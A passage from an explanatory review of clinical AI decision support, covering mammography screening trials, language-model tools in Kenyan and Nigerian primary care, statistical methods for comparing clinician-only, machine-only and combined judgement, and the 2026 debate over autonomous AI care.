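The trial also tested a single program in one country, with one type of mammography equipment and fairly experienced radiologists, as Science Media Centre Spain notes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version of the program used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rules more than half of those examinations would have gone to only one radiologist.

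### A language model in Kenyan clinics

A missed case is harder to define in primary care than in mammography, where the question is narrow and the answer fairly clear. A primary care clinician may see a baby with a fever and then an adult with back pain. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. The tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed.

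The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, AI Consult checked the record and raised its green, yellow and red alerts. The other 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off. The clinicians knew which group they were in, but the patients did not, and neither did the research assistants who telephoned patients 3 and 14 days later or the family doctors who decided whether treatment had failed.

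Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and suffering an error such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Missed diagnoses are only one part of this main outcome, so the trial has no false negative rate. A missed case also counts only if it comes to light within 14 days, which unnoticed high blood pressure would rarely do.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher), but the difference was not statistically significant.

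It may seem odd that the tool looks slightly worse before the adjustment and better after it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and only 90 with it, while another contributed 401 without it and 1,088 with it. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
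|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic, but looks harmful overall because most patients treated with it attend the clinic where failures are common. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain. The raw figures of 2.2% and 2.0% are therefore poor evidence of harm, and the adjusted figure is only weak evidence of benefit.

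The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, assuming a design effect of 1.5 (an intraclass correlation of about 0.006). Few tools are likely to halve the failure rate, since it also depends on whether patients take their medicine and how ill they were at the start. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would require about 16,000 patients per group, more than three times as many as this trial had.

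Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, but warn that the lack of a difference is not evidence that it is as safe as normal care. They had set no non-inferiority margin. Deaths and hospital admissions were also too rare to compare, affecting 14 patients in the tool's group and 17 in the other. The confidence interval includes odds of death or admission almost twice as high with the tool. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

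#### Better decisions on paper

Family doctors also reviewed the notes of 2,000 consultations. Notes written with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan. Chance can't easily explain either result.

Korom and colleagues had found much the same a few months earlier in 39,849 visits to 15 of these clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

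The patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

The studies are compatible, because fewer errors in the notes need not mean many fewer treatment failures. If about a third of visits involve a diagnostic error but treatment fails in only 2%, most of those errors cause no apparent harm within two weeks. Many patients in primary care have infections that clear up regardless of what the clinician records.

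Even if the tool prevented 16% of treatment failures, matching the fall in diagnostic errors, the failure rate would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Assuming the same design effect, a trial would need about 41,000 patients per group to detect this drop. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000 per group, so its result is consistent with either a reduction of this size or no effect.

The ratings may also overstate the improvement in care. Doctors who rate care from notes see only what the clinician wrote down, and the tool encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the earlier study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be better record-keeping. The raters also agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error. Each judgement is therefore uncertain, although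 low agreement alone would tend to hide a real difference.

Patients' reports are also imperfect. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently judge a clinic by whether they leave with the medicine they wanted. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore improve treatment but disappoint some patients.

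How clinicians used the tool may also have mattered. In the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians, told them how often they left red alerts unresolved, and praised those who used the tool well. In the first month, before this began, diagnostic errors fell by only 6%, which could have been due to chance. The later trial offered no extra incentives. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and considered 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians had followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

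Contamination of the control group could have hidden some of the tool's benefit. A technical error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, affecting 45 consultations. The trial also began only four days after the end of the earlier study, in which clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If some of these clinicians joined the control group, they would have kept part of what they had learned.

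OpenAI funded the earlier study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

### Judging the same plan before and after

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, checked decisions against more than a written note. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a plan, then revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment, so no patient's care depended on the model.

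The doctor later rated both versions of the health worker's plan, shown in random order, without knowing which was which. A software error initially put the original plan first every time, so the ratings cover only the last 491 patients. Patients with relevant symptoms could also have laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, even if no clinician had thought to order them.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They nearly always said that the model had helped them provide better care, but the laboratory results gave little support to that view. In the table, a missed case is a patient who tested positive on a test that the health worker or doctor had not ordered. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

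| | Patients with the condition | Missed before the model's comments | Missed after them | Missed by the clinic's doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 45 | 44 | 45 |
| Total | 79 | 60 | 59 | 63 |

The model's comments led health workers to order more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, but almost all the extra tests were negative. The additional missed case of malaria came from a health worker's mistake. The model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

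The doctors at the clinic missed as many cases as the health workers did. If the researchers had used the doctors' decisions as their only reference standard, they would have overlooked most of these misses. But the tests covered only three conditions, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare.

The doctors' ratings were hardly more encouraging. They judged that about 43% of plans lacked a diagnosis that needed treatment, both before and after the model's comments. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%. As in other sequential designs, the second look should, if anything, have made the model appear more helpful than it was.

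Three academic doctors then read the notes of 59 of these patients, chosen mainly because the clinic's doctors had seen serious errors or large changes in those notes. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the clinic's doctors found a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

This may help to explain the Kenyan results, since people who read the notes saw an improvement that people who had met the patients did not. The evidence is weak, however, because the confidence intervals for the two falls overlap. It is also unclear who was right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the extra care that the model recommended. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about the long-term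 risks, or that the clinic's doctors may have known better which patients would keep taking their medicine.

Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. Of the changes they made, 58% brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 53% of all the changes the model recommended, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the helpful advice. The model also depended on what the health workers had written. When the researchers gave it the doctors' descriptions of the same patients, its advice on tests improved a little, but much of its advice still differed from the doctors' decisions.

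### A large study without randomisation

The German mammography study PRAIM was more than four times the size of MASAI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the study's 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI program for each examination. Two radiologists still read every examination, and it counted as machine-supported if at least one of them used the program.

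This freedom caused a problem the researchers had not expected. Before choosing how to read an examination, radiologists could see in their worklist whether the machine had tagged it as normal. Some read the normal ones with the machine, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. Women with cancer were therefore more likely to end up in the group without the machine.

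The researchers had to change their analysis. For each examination, they estimated how likely the radiologists were to use the machine, given who they were and whether it had tagged the examination as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations for which either choice was about equally likely. This adjustment changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | With the machine | Without it | Difference |
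|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

More than half of the reported rise in cancer detection comes from the adjustment, which also turns a large rise in recalls into a slight fall. The adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth. The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, and the results hardly changed when they also adjusted for age and breast density. But no adjustment can correct for unrecorded factors, such as a radiologist's habit of changing software when an image looked difficult. Radiologists in MASAI could not change software in this way.

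A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. It narrows the confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for unrecorded differences between the groups of women, so a biased result only looks more precise.

PRAIM also can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed. The researchers allowed at least 200 days for diagnoses to reach the records, which was long enough to count cancers found by screening but not interval cancers. After adjustment, using the machine was associated with one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. About 60% of that increase was cancer confined to the milk ducts, which may never become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers detected could have been due to chance.

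The study gives one direct count of cancers that may have been missed without the machine. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the machine had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. Of the women in those 1,077 cases, 204 had cancer. The researchers say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have noticed some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the machine had tagged as normal.

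PRAIM mainly adds evidence from varied conditions. It covered 12 screening sites and equipment from five manufacturers, and the developer updated the machine's models three times during the study. Detection rose under these conditions too, so the higher detection in MASAI is less likely to be specific to its Swedish radiologists or equipment.

The size of the benefit in one programme is hard to predict from another's results, because each uses the machine differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, combined MASAI with a trial in which a machine replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which it assisted a single radiologist. The pooled detection rate was 13% higher with a machine, but the confidence interval ran from 17% lower to 55% higher. The reviewers advise against using this figure, because the three studies were designed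 to answer different questions.

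## Does the combination beat both alternatives?

The trials in Sweden, Kenya and Nigeria compared clinicians' decisions with and without a machine's help. None of them had a group of patients for whom the machine decided alone. The trials can therefore show whether clinicians miss fewer cases with the machine, but not whether the machine alone would miss even fewer.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose keeping combined judgement only if it outperforms both clinician-only and machine-only judgement. Each gain is the combined result minus the result of the alternative, and both gains must exceed zero or a larger minimum that the hospital sets in advance.

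In the running example, sensitivity is 80% for the clinicians, 90% for the machine and 85% for the combination. On missed cases, the combination therefore gains 5 percentage points over the clinicians but loses 5 to the machine, and fails the rule. On specificity it loses 1 point to the clinicians and gains 4 over the machine, so it fails again. It can still pass when a cost ratio puts both errors on one scale. Here the gains are reductions in expected cost per 10,000 patients, measured in false alarms:

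| Cost ratio | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the machine | Beats both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −49 | +346 | No |
| 50 | +151 | +146 | Yes |
| 100 | +401 | −104 | No |

If a missed case is counted as 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the machine alone would do less harm than the clinician and machine combined, but a study that only compared clinicians with and without the machine would favour the combination.

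Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that comparing the combination with the human alone can be enough where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. A hospital in this position may have to ignore whether the combination also outperforms the machine alone.

### Two tests without a correction

The two-gain rule requires two significance tests but no correction for multiple testing, because the combination has to pass both. If the combination is no better than the machine, the test comparing them has at most a 5% chance of showing a gain by luck, and requiring a second test to pass cannot raise that chance. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

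As with paired tests of sensitivity and specificity, researchers should plan for 90% power on each comparison to have at least 80% power to show that the combination beats both alternatives. Khosravi and Huo show that the harder comparison then determines the study's size. Suppose the combination's gain over each alternative has a standard deviation of 0.4 between cases, and averages 0.05 over the clinician and 0.02 over the machine. By their formula, the comparison with the clinician needs about 550 cases and the comparison with the machine about 3,400, so the study needs 3,400.

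### Estimating the gains from a randomised trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues show how much researchers can learn about machine-only, clinician-only and combined decisions from a trial that tests only the last two. For each patient, researchers decide at random whether the clinician sees the machine's advice, and they record the advice either way. Patients must not know which group they are in, so that the advice can affect them only through the clinician's decision. Seeing the advice for one patient must also not change how the clinician treats the next. Such a change is called contamination.

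The method fixes the loss from a false negative at 1 and lets the loss from a false positive, ℓ, vary:

average loss = share of patients who are false negatives + ℓ × share of patients who are false positives

Both are shares of all patients, sick or healthy. The loss ℓ is one divided by the cost ratio, so an ℓ of 0.02 means 50 false positives are as bad as one false negative.

The obstacle is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whose true condition anyone sees. Suppose clinicians are deciding whether to give a preventive treatment. If they leave a patient untreated, researchers can wait to see whether the illness develops. If they treat a patient who then stays well, nobody knows whether the treatment was necessary. With 10,000 patients in each group and the error rates of the running example, the researchers would see this:

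| | Clinician-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated and became ill (false negatives) | 20 | 15 |
| Untreated and stayed well (true negatives) | 9,405 | 9,306 |
| Treated, need unknown | 575 | 679 |

The table shows 5 fewer false negatives in the combined group, but it doesn't show how many of the treated patients in each group were false positives. Because the groups were randomised, both should contain about the same number, H, of people who would have stayed well without treatment. Each of these people is either a true negative or a false positive, so there are H − 9,405 false positives in the clinician-only group and H − 9,306 in the combined group. Subtracting the first from the second removes H and gives 99 more false positives in the combined group, even though neither total is known.

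The combination therefore changes the loss by −5 + 99ℓ per 10,000 patients. It reduces the loss if ℓ is below 0.0505, or equivalently if the cost ratio is above 19.8. The complete table of errors gave the same boundary.

The method needs the outcome of every untreated patient. If follow-up found only half the missed cases in each group, the researchers would estimate 2.5 fewer misses and about 101 more false positives, and the boundary would double to about 41. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what would happen without treatment. An untreated patient who falls ill therefore counts as a missed case even if treatment would not have prevented the illness.

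#### Why the machine alone gets only a range

No patient in this trial gets a decision from the machine alone, but researchers can compare its recorded advice with what the clinicians did. Where the two agree, the machine alone would have led to the same result, but where they disagree, its result is harder to determine.

Suppose that in the clinician-only group, the machine would have treated 705 patients whom the clinicians left untreated. Researchers can see that 15 of them became ill and 690 stayed well, so the machine would have prevented 15 misses and caused 690 unnecessary treatments. Suppose the clinicians also treated 200 patients whom the machine would have left untreated. Nobody knows how many of those 200 needed treatment, so the machine could have missed anywhere from 0 to 200 cases, while sparing the rest an unnecessary treatment.

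At a cost ratio of 10, letting the machine decide would do extra harm equivalent to 340 to 2,540 false alarms, so the clinicians are better however many of those 200 patients were missed cases. At a cost ratio of 50, the range runs from 260 fewer to 9,940 more, so the trial can't show which is better. Giving missed cases more weight widens the range in this example because each of the 200 patients might be a missed case.

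Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by also using data from the combined group, where clinicians may have left similar patients untreated. The range is narrower when clinicians and the machine seldom disagree. The problem is smaller in much of diagnosis, because a definitive test on flagged patients would show how many of the 200 were ill.

#### Which cost ratios favour which option

Researchers can repeat the significance test at many values of the cost ratio ℓ instead of choosing one, a procedure called inverting the test. At some values they can reject the hypothesis that clinicians alone are at least as good as the combination, which is evidence that the combination is better. At others they can reject the opposite hypothesis, which is evidence that clinicians alone are better. At the remaining values they can reject neither hypothesis.

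With 10,000 patients in each group of the example, the data would favour clinicians alone at cost ratios below about 4 and be ambiguous above that, because chance could easily explain a fall from 20 missed cases to 15. With 200,000 patients in each group and the same error rates, the data would favour clinicians alone below about 13 and the combination above about 36. Researchers comparing clinicians with the machine alone test both ends of the range and prefer the machine only if even its worst case is clearly better.

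Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from a trial in bail hearings, where showing judges a risk score did not significantly change their errors.

### What the experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured humans alone, machines alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. To compare results across experiments, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of individual results. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the human or machine alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

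The result depended heavily on whether humans or the machine did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when humans were better, but fell 0.54 short of the machine when the machine was better. One of the pooled papers shows both patterns with the same experimental design. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the machine 73% and the combination 90%. When spotting fake reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

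Those experiments mostly predate chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. The combination did 0.53 better than humans alone and 0.35 worse than the better of human or machine alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be compared with the machine alone. Picking the better performer after seeing the results favours whichever was lucky, so the true shortfall may be somewhat smaller.

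Both analyses cover many fields, but studies of medicine alone reach similar conclusions. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that machines can help clinicians, but that the combination rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the machine alone.

#### Six clinical settings

Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two reader studies, one of chest X-rays and one of melanoma, a skin cancer. The machine alone, clinicians alone and clinicians using the machine each gave a probability of disease for each case. The score is 1 minus the squared error of that probability. A clinician who gives a 70% chance of disease to a patient who has it is off by 0.3 and scores 1 − 0.09, or 0.91.

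The table gives the gains in hundredths of a point, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The X-ray study used two versions of the experiment, here called A and B.

| Setting | Readings | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.56 (0.05 to 1.07) | −1.75 (−2.83 to −0.67) |
| X-ray A, with history | 1,977 | +0.24 (−0.37 to 0.85) | −1.43 (−2.66 to −0.20) |
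| X-ray B, no patient history | 875 | +1.85 (0.42 to 3.28) | −2.46 (−4.24 to −0.68) |
| X-ray B, with history | 875 | +1.06 (−0.43 to 2.55) | −1.57 (−3.00 to −0.14) |
| Melanoma, machine's advice | 1,508 | +8.36 (6.26 to 10.46) | −2.06 (−4.18 to 0.06) |
| Melanoma, advice with explanations | 1,508 | +7.13 (5.03 to 9.23) | −3.28 (−5.40 to −1.16) |

In all six settings, across 8,723 readings, clinicians did better with the machine than without it but worse than the machine alone. Chance could explain two of the six improvements over the clinician alone and, narrowly, one of the six shortfalls against the machine alone. The settings also come from only two studies, so the six results are not fully independent.

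The score doesn't count missed cases either. It penalises a 30% risk estimate for a sick patient exactly as much as a 70% estimate for a healthy one. A clinician who raises a sick patient's estimate from 60% to 80% improves the score without changing any decision to recall. The machine may therefore have scored better partly because its probabilities were more accurate, and the results don't show which way of deciding would have sent fewer sick patients home.

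#### Seven more studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, had more encouraging results. In three of seven clinical studies, the combination was more accurate than both the clinicians and the machine:

| Study | Clinician-only | Machine-only | Combined | Beats both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | No |
| Heart recordings | 59% | 70% | 66% | No |
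| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | No |
| Endoscopy, small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | No |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | Yes |
| Endoscopy, growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Yes |

The combination beat both alternatives in the three studies where the clinicians were more accurate, and in none of the four where the machine was. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

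Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages clinicians from correcting it. Their counts support a simpler explanation. When clinicians were right and the machine was wrong, they kept their answer 85% of the time in the bleeding study and 78% in the colitis study, where the machine was weaker. When they were wrong and the machine was right, they kept their answer 63% of the time in the bleeding study and 66% in the colitis study. The main difference was in who was right when they disagreed. In the bleeding study, the machine was right in 1,025 disagreements and the clinicians in 485, so clinicians' reluctance to change their answers did more harm there.

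The seven studies have their own weaknesses. Five simulated the machine, and the combination beat both alternatives in only one of those. The combination beat both in the two studies that used a real program, but the large gain on spinal X-rays comes from only 288 readings. The clinicians always answered before seeing the advice, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. In the study of bowel growths, they corrected a wrong first answer 245 times when the machine was also wrong.

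### Checking after adoption

Once a hospital has adopted combined judgement, it no longer sees what the clinician or the machine would have decided alone. Khosravi and Huo propose replaying some cases. In a clinician-only replay, another clinician judges the case without the machine, and in a machine-only replay, the hospital runs the machine by itself. Replaying every case would be too expensive, so their method gives each case a probability of each kind of replay.

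A case is more likely to be replayed when its result is hard to predict from what the hospital already knows, when the combination is close to failing that comparison, and when the replay takes few resources. The probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the resources needed, so a replay that takes four times as many is half as likely, other things being equal. To estimate the gains, the hospital predicts the result for every case and corrects the prediction where it has a replay. If a case had a one-in-five chance of being replayed, its correction counts five times.

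When one comparison was much harder than the other, the method correctly identified the combination as better than both alternatives in 77% of simulations, compared with 65% for a standard way of dividing the same budget. When the comparisons were equally hard, the standard way succeeded more often, in 44% of simulations compared with 39%.

In medicine the machine's own output is usually cheap to record, so most of the money would go on clinicians' time. But a clinician who rereads an old case knows that no patient depends on the answer, so these replays have the same weakness as a reader study.

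### The dispute over care without doctors

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 essay in JAMA, which argues that machine-only care may soon surpass both doctors and doctors who use AI. According to the essay, language models already do better than doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. It argues that when a machine is consistently better alone, a doctor who checks its work tends to make the result worse, partly because highly trained people distrust advice from algorithms. Doctors' own skills may also decline as they rely on AI. The essay predicts that machines will be ready to work alone in some areas of care by 2030.

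Two of the four authors have a direct financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The other two are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, and Abe Baker-Butler.

The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, insists in Owens (2026), *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that doctors have to stay involved, and he doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He also objected that some of the studies in the essay were simulations and that some contradicted its conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Wired article.

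Robert Wachter, a doctor who writes about AI, agrees with more of the essay. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he accepts that AI often outperforms doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors' involvement may then worsen the results. But he thinks the essay undervalues what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He had also cited an Oxford study in which a model diagnosed much less accurately when ordinary people described the case to it than when it received a written summary.

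Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the people in the Oxford study, unlike real patients, were describing someone else's symptoms. They prefer a study in which expert doctors rated a Google system above other doctors at questioning patients. But those patients were actors, who were also describing symptoms they didn't have.

Their better evidence is a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI system questioned patients online and recommended treatments. Doctors who saw the same patients and had access to the AI's recommendations made worse recommendations than the AI did. This directly compares combined judgement with machine-only judgement, although the doctors may not have read the AI's advice.

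#### How well each side's case holds up

Whyte's objection about simulations is fair. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases rather than real patients. Some comparisons were also unfair to doctors. In one, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many difficult cases as doctors who were not allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A trial of an AI system that adjusted insulin doses did involve real patients, who reached the right dose in 15 days instead of more than 56. But the trial compared the machine with standard care, so it provides no evidence that a doctor working with the machine would have done worse.

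The claim that doctors worsen the results of a machine that outperforms them has broader support. It fits both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses, all six of Khosravi and Huo's settings and four of Campagner and colleagues' seven studies. But it is only a tendency. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the machine alone and doctors who used a version of it designed for collaboration.

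The evidence has a larger gap on missed cases, because almost all of these results are averages that treat every error alike. Vaccaro and colleagues warned in 2024 that when rare errors do extreme harm, as in radiology, it may be worth keeping a human who prevents them even if the machine is more accurate overall. But a clinician can also cause a missed case by overruling a correct alarm. To show which effect is larger, a study would have to report sensitivity and specificity for the machine alone, the clinician alone and the two combined.

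The American Medical Association's position has its own weakness, because if simulations are poor evidence that machines can work alone, they are also poor evidence that adding a doctor makes care safer. In the Nigerian study, the clinics' own doctors, working without a machine, missed 63 of 79 conditions that laboratory tests revealed. People's willingness to let a machine treat their chest pain matters for consent, but it doesn't show which approach would miss fewer heart attacks.

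Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, also urges caution, based on medicine's long experience with quality improvement. Researchers traditionally judge care by its resources, its processes and its outcomes for patients. Most of the essay's evidence concerns processes, such as naming the right diagnosis. That may not be enough, because in the Kenyan trial better decisions in the notes did not clearly improve patients' health.

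Machine-only judgement would still need people to supervise it. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography program on new patients, it would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first reader. The researchers corrected this by raising its thresholds. Staff had to watch the overall recall rate to find the fault, but no doctor had to check every image. A hospital could therefore let a machine decide about individual patients while people monitor its errors.

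A trial with a third group, in which the machine decides alone, would test the essay's claim directly. In the running example, showing that the machine's false negative rate of 10% is lower than the combination's 15% would take about 680 sick patients in each group, which at 1% prevalence means enrolling about 68,000 patients per group. Such a trial would be easiest to justify where machines already give results without a specialist, as in screening for diabetic eye disease.

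## How a combined decision misses a case

In the running example, the machine alone misses 10 of the 100 sick patients, yet clinicians who see its output miss 15. Some of those 15 are patients whom neither the clinicians nor the machine would have found alone. One of the two would have found each of the others, but the combined decision missed them. The size of each group depends on how often clinicians and the machine miss the same patients.

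### When both miss the same patient

Suppose clinicians miss 20% of sick patients and the machine misses 10%. If their errors are independent, a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and both miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. In practice, a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see, so the errors tend to be correlated. If the two false negative rates are a and b and the correlation is r, the share of sick patients whom both miss is:

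both miss = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the machine and the clinicians both miss 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, or 8% of cases. The correlation can't exceed 0.67 here, because at that point the clinicians miss everyone the machine misses.

A hospital could combine the two judgements with a fixed rule, flagging a patient if either the clinician or the machine does, or only if both do. The table shows the results of both rules for the example's 10,000 patients, assuming that the clinician's and the machine's false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

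| Who must flag the patient | Correlation | Missed cases (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 2 | about 1,435 |
| Either | 0.5 | 8 | about 1,110 |
| Both | 0 | 28 | about 50 |
| Both | 0.5 | 22 | about 375 |

At a correlation of 0.5, flagging everyone whom either the machine or the clinician flags catches 7 of the 15 cases that combined judgement misses, but adds about 516 false alarms. This rule is better only if one missed case is worse than about 74 false alarms.

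Clinicians who see a machine's output follow neither rule. At a correlation of 0.5, the machine finds 12 of the 20 patients whom clinicians miss unaided. If seeing the output reduces the clinicians' misses from 20 to 15, and they keep the 2 patients whom they find unaided but the machine misses, they have accepted 5 of the 12 correct flags and rejected 7. If they drop those 2 patients because the machine didn't flag them, they have accepted 7 correct flags and rejected 5. The total is 15 either way, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians only trusted the machine too little or also trusted it too much in some cases.

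The correlation between errors is hard to measure because researchers have to find the patients whom everyone missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on 115 cancers from a German screening unit. The average radiologist missed 27 of them and the program missed 13. If the errors were independent, both would have missed about 3, and the published figures imply about 4, so the errors look almost unrelated. But the women were not followed up for long, so the 115 include only cancers that the program or at least one of two radiologists flagged. Any cancers that all three missed were not counted, and including them would raise the correlation.

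### Overruling a correct flag

Where two people read each mammogram, arbitration settles their disagreements. If a machine replaces one reader, people can reject its correct flags during arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Kelly's study of Google's program, measured how often this happens.

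The study used mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions. One version of the process kept the decisions of the two original readers, and the other replaced the second reader with the program. One centre arbitrated only disagreements and the other arbitrated every recall, which produced 8,732 cases for arbitration across both versions. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, judged these cases. They saw the current images, any earlier ones, the first reader's opinion, and either the second reader's opinion or the areas the program had marked.

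The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table shows how many of these women at least one reader (human or machine) had flagged, and how many were still due for recall after arbitration. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two readers: before → after | Reader and machine: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
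| At the original screen | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 → 347 | 473 → 356 |

Before arbitration, the reader and the machine had flagged 70 more cancers than the two readers. Arbitration cut that lead to 9, which could be due to chance, and so removed nearly all of the machine's advantage in finding cancers early. Reading with the machine still met the study's non-inferiority margin on both sensitivity and specificity, and would have cut reading time by an estimated 36–44%.

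Pairs of readers also rejected correct human flags. They rejected the flags on 26 of the 352 cancers that the screening service had found, even though they could see two human opinions. Among cancers found later, they upheld the flags on 21 of the 51 flagged by human readers, compared with 31 of the 124 flagged by the reader or the machine.

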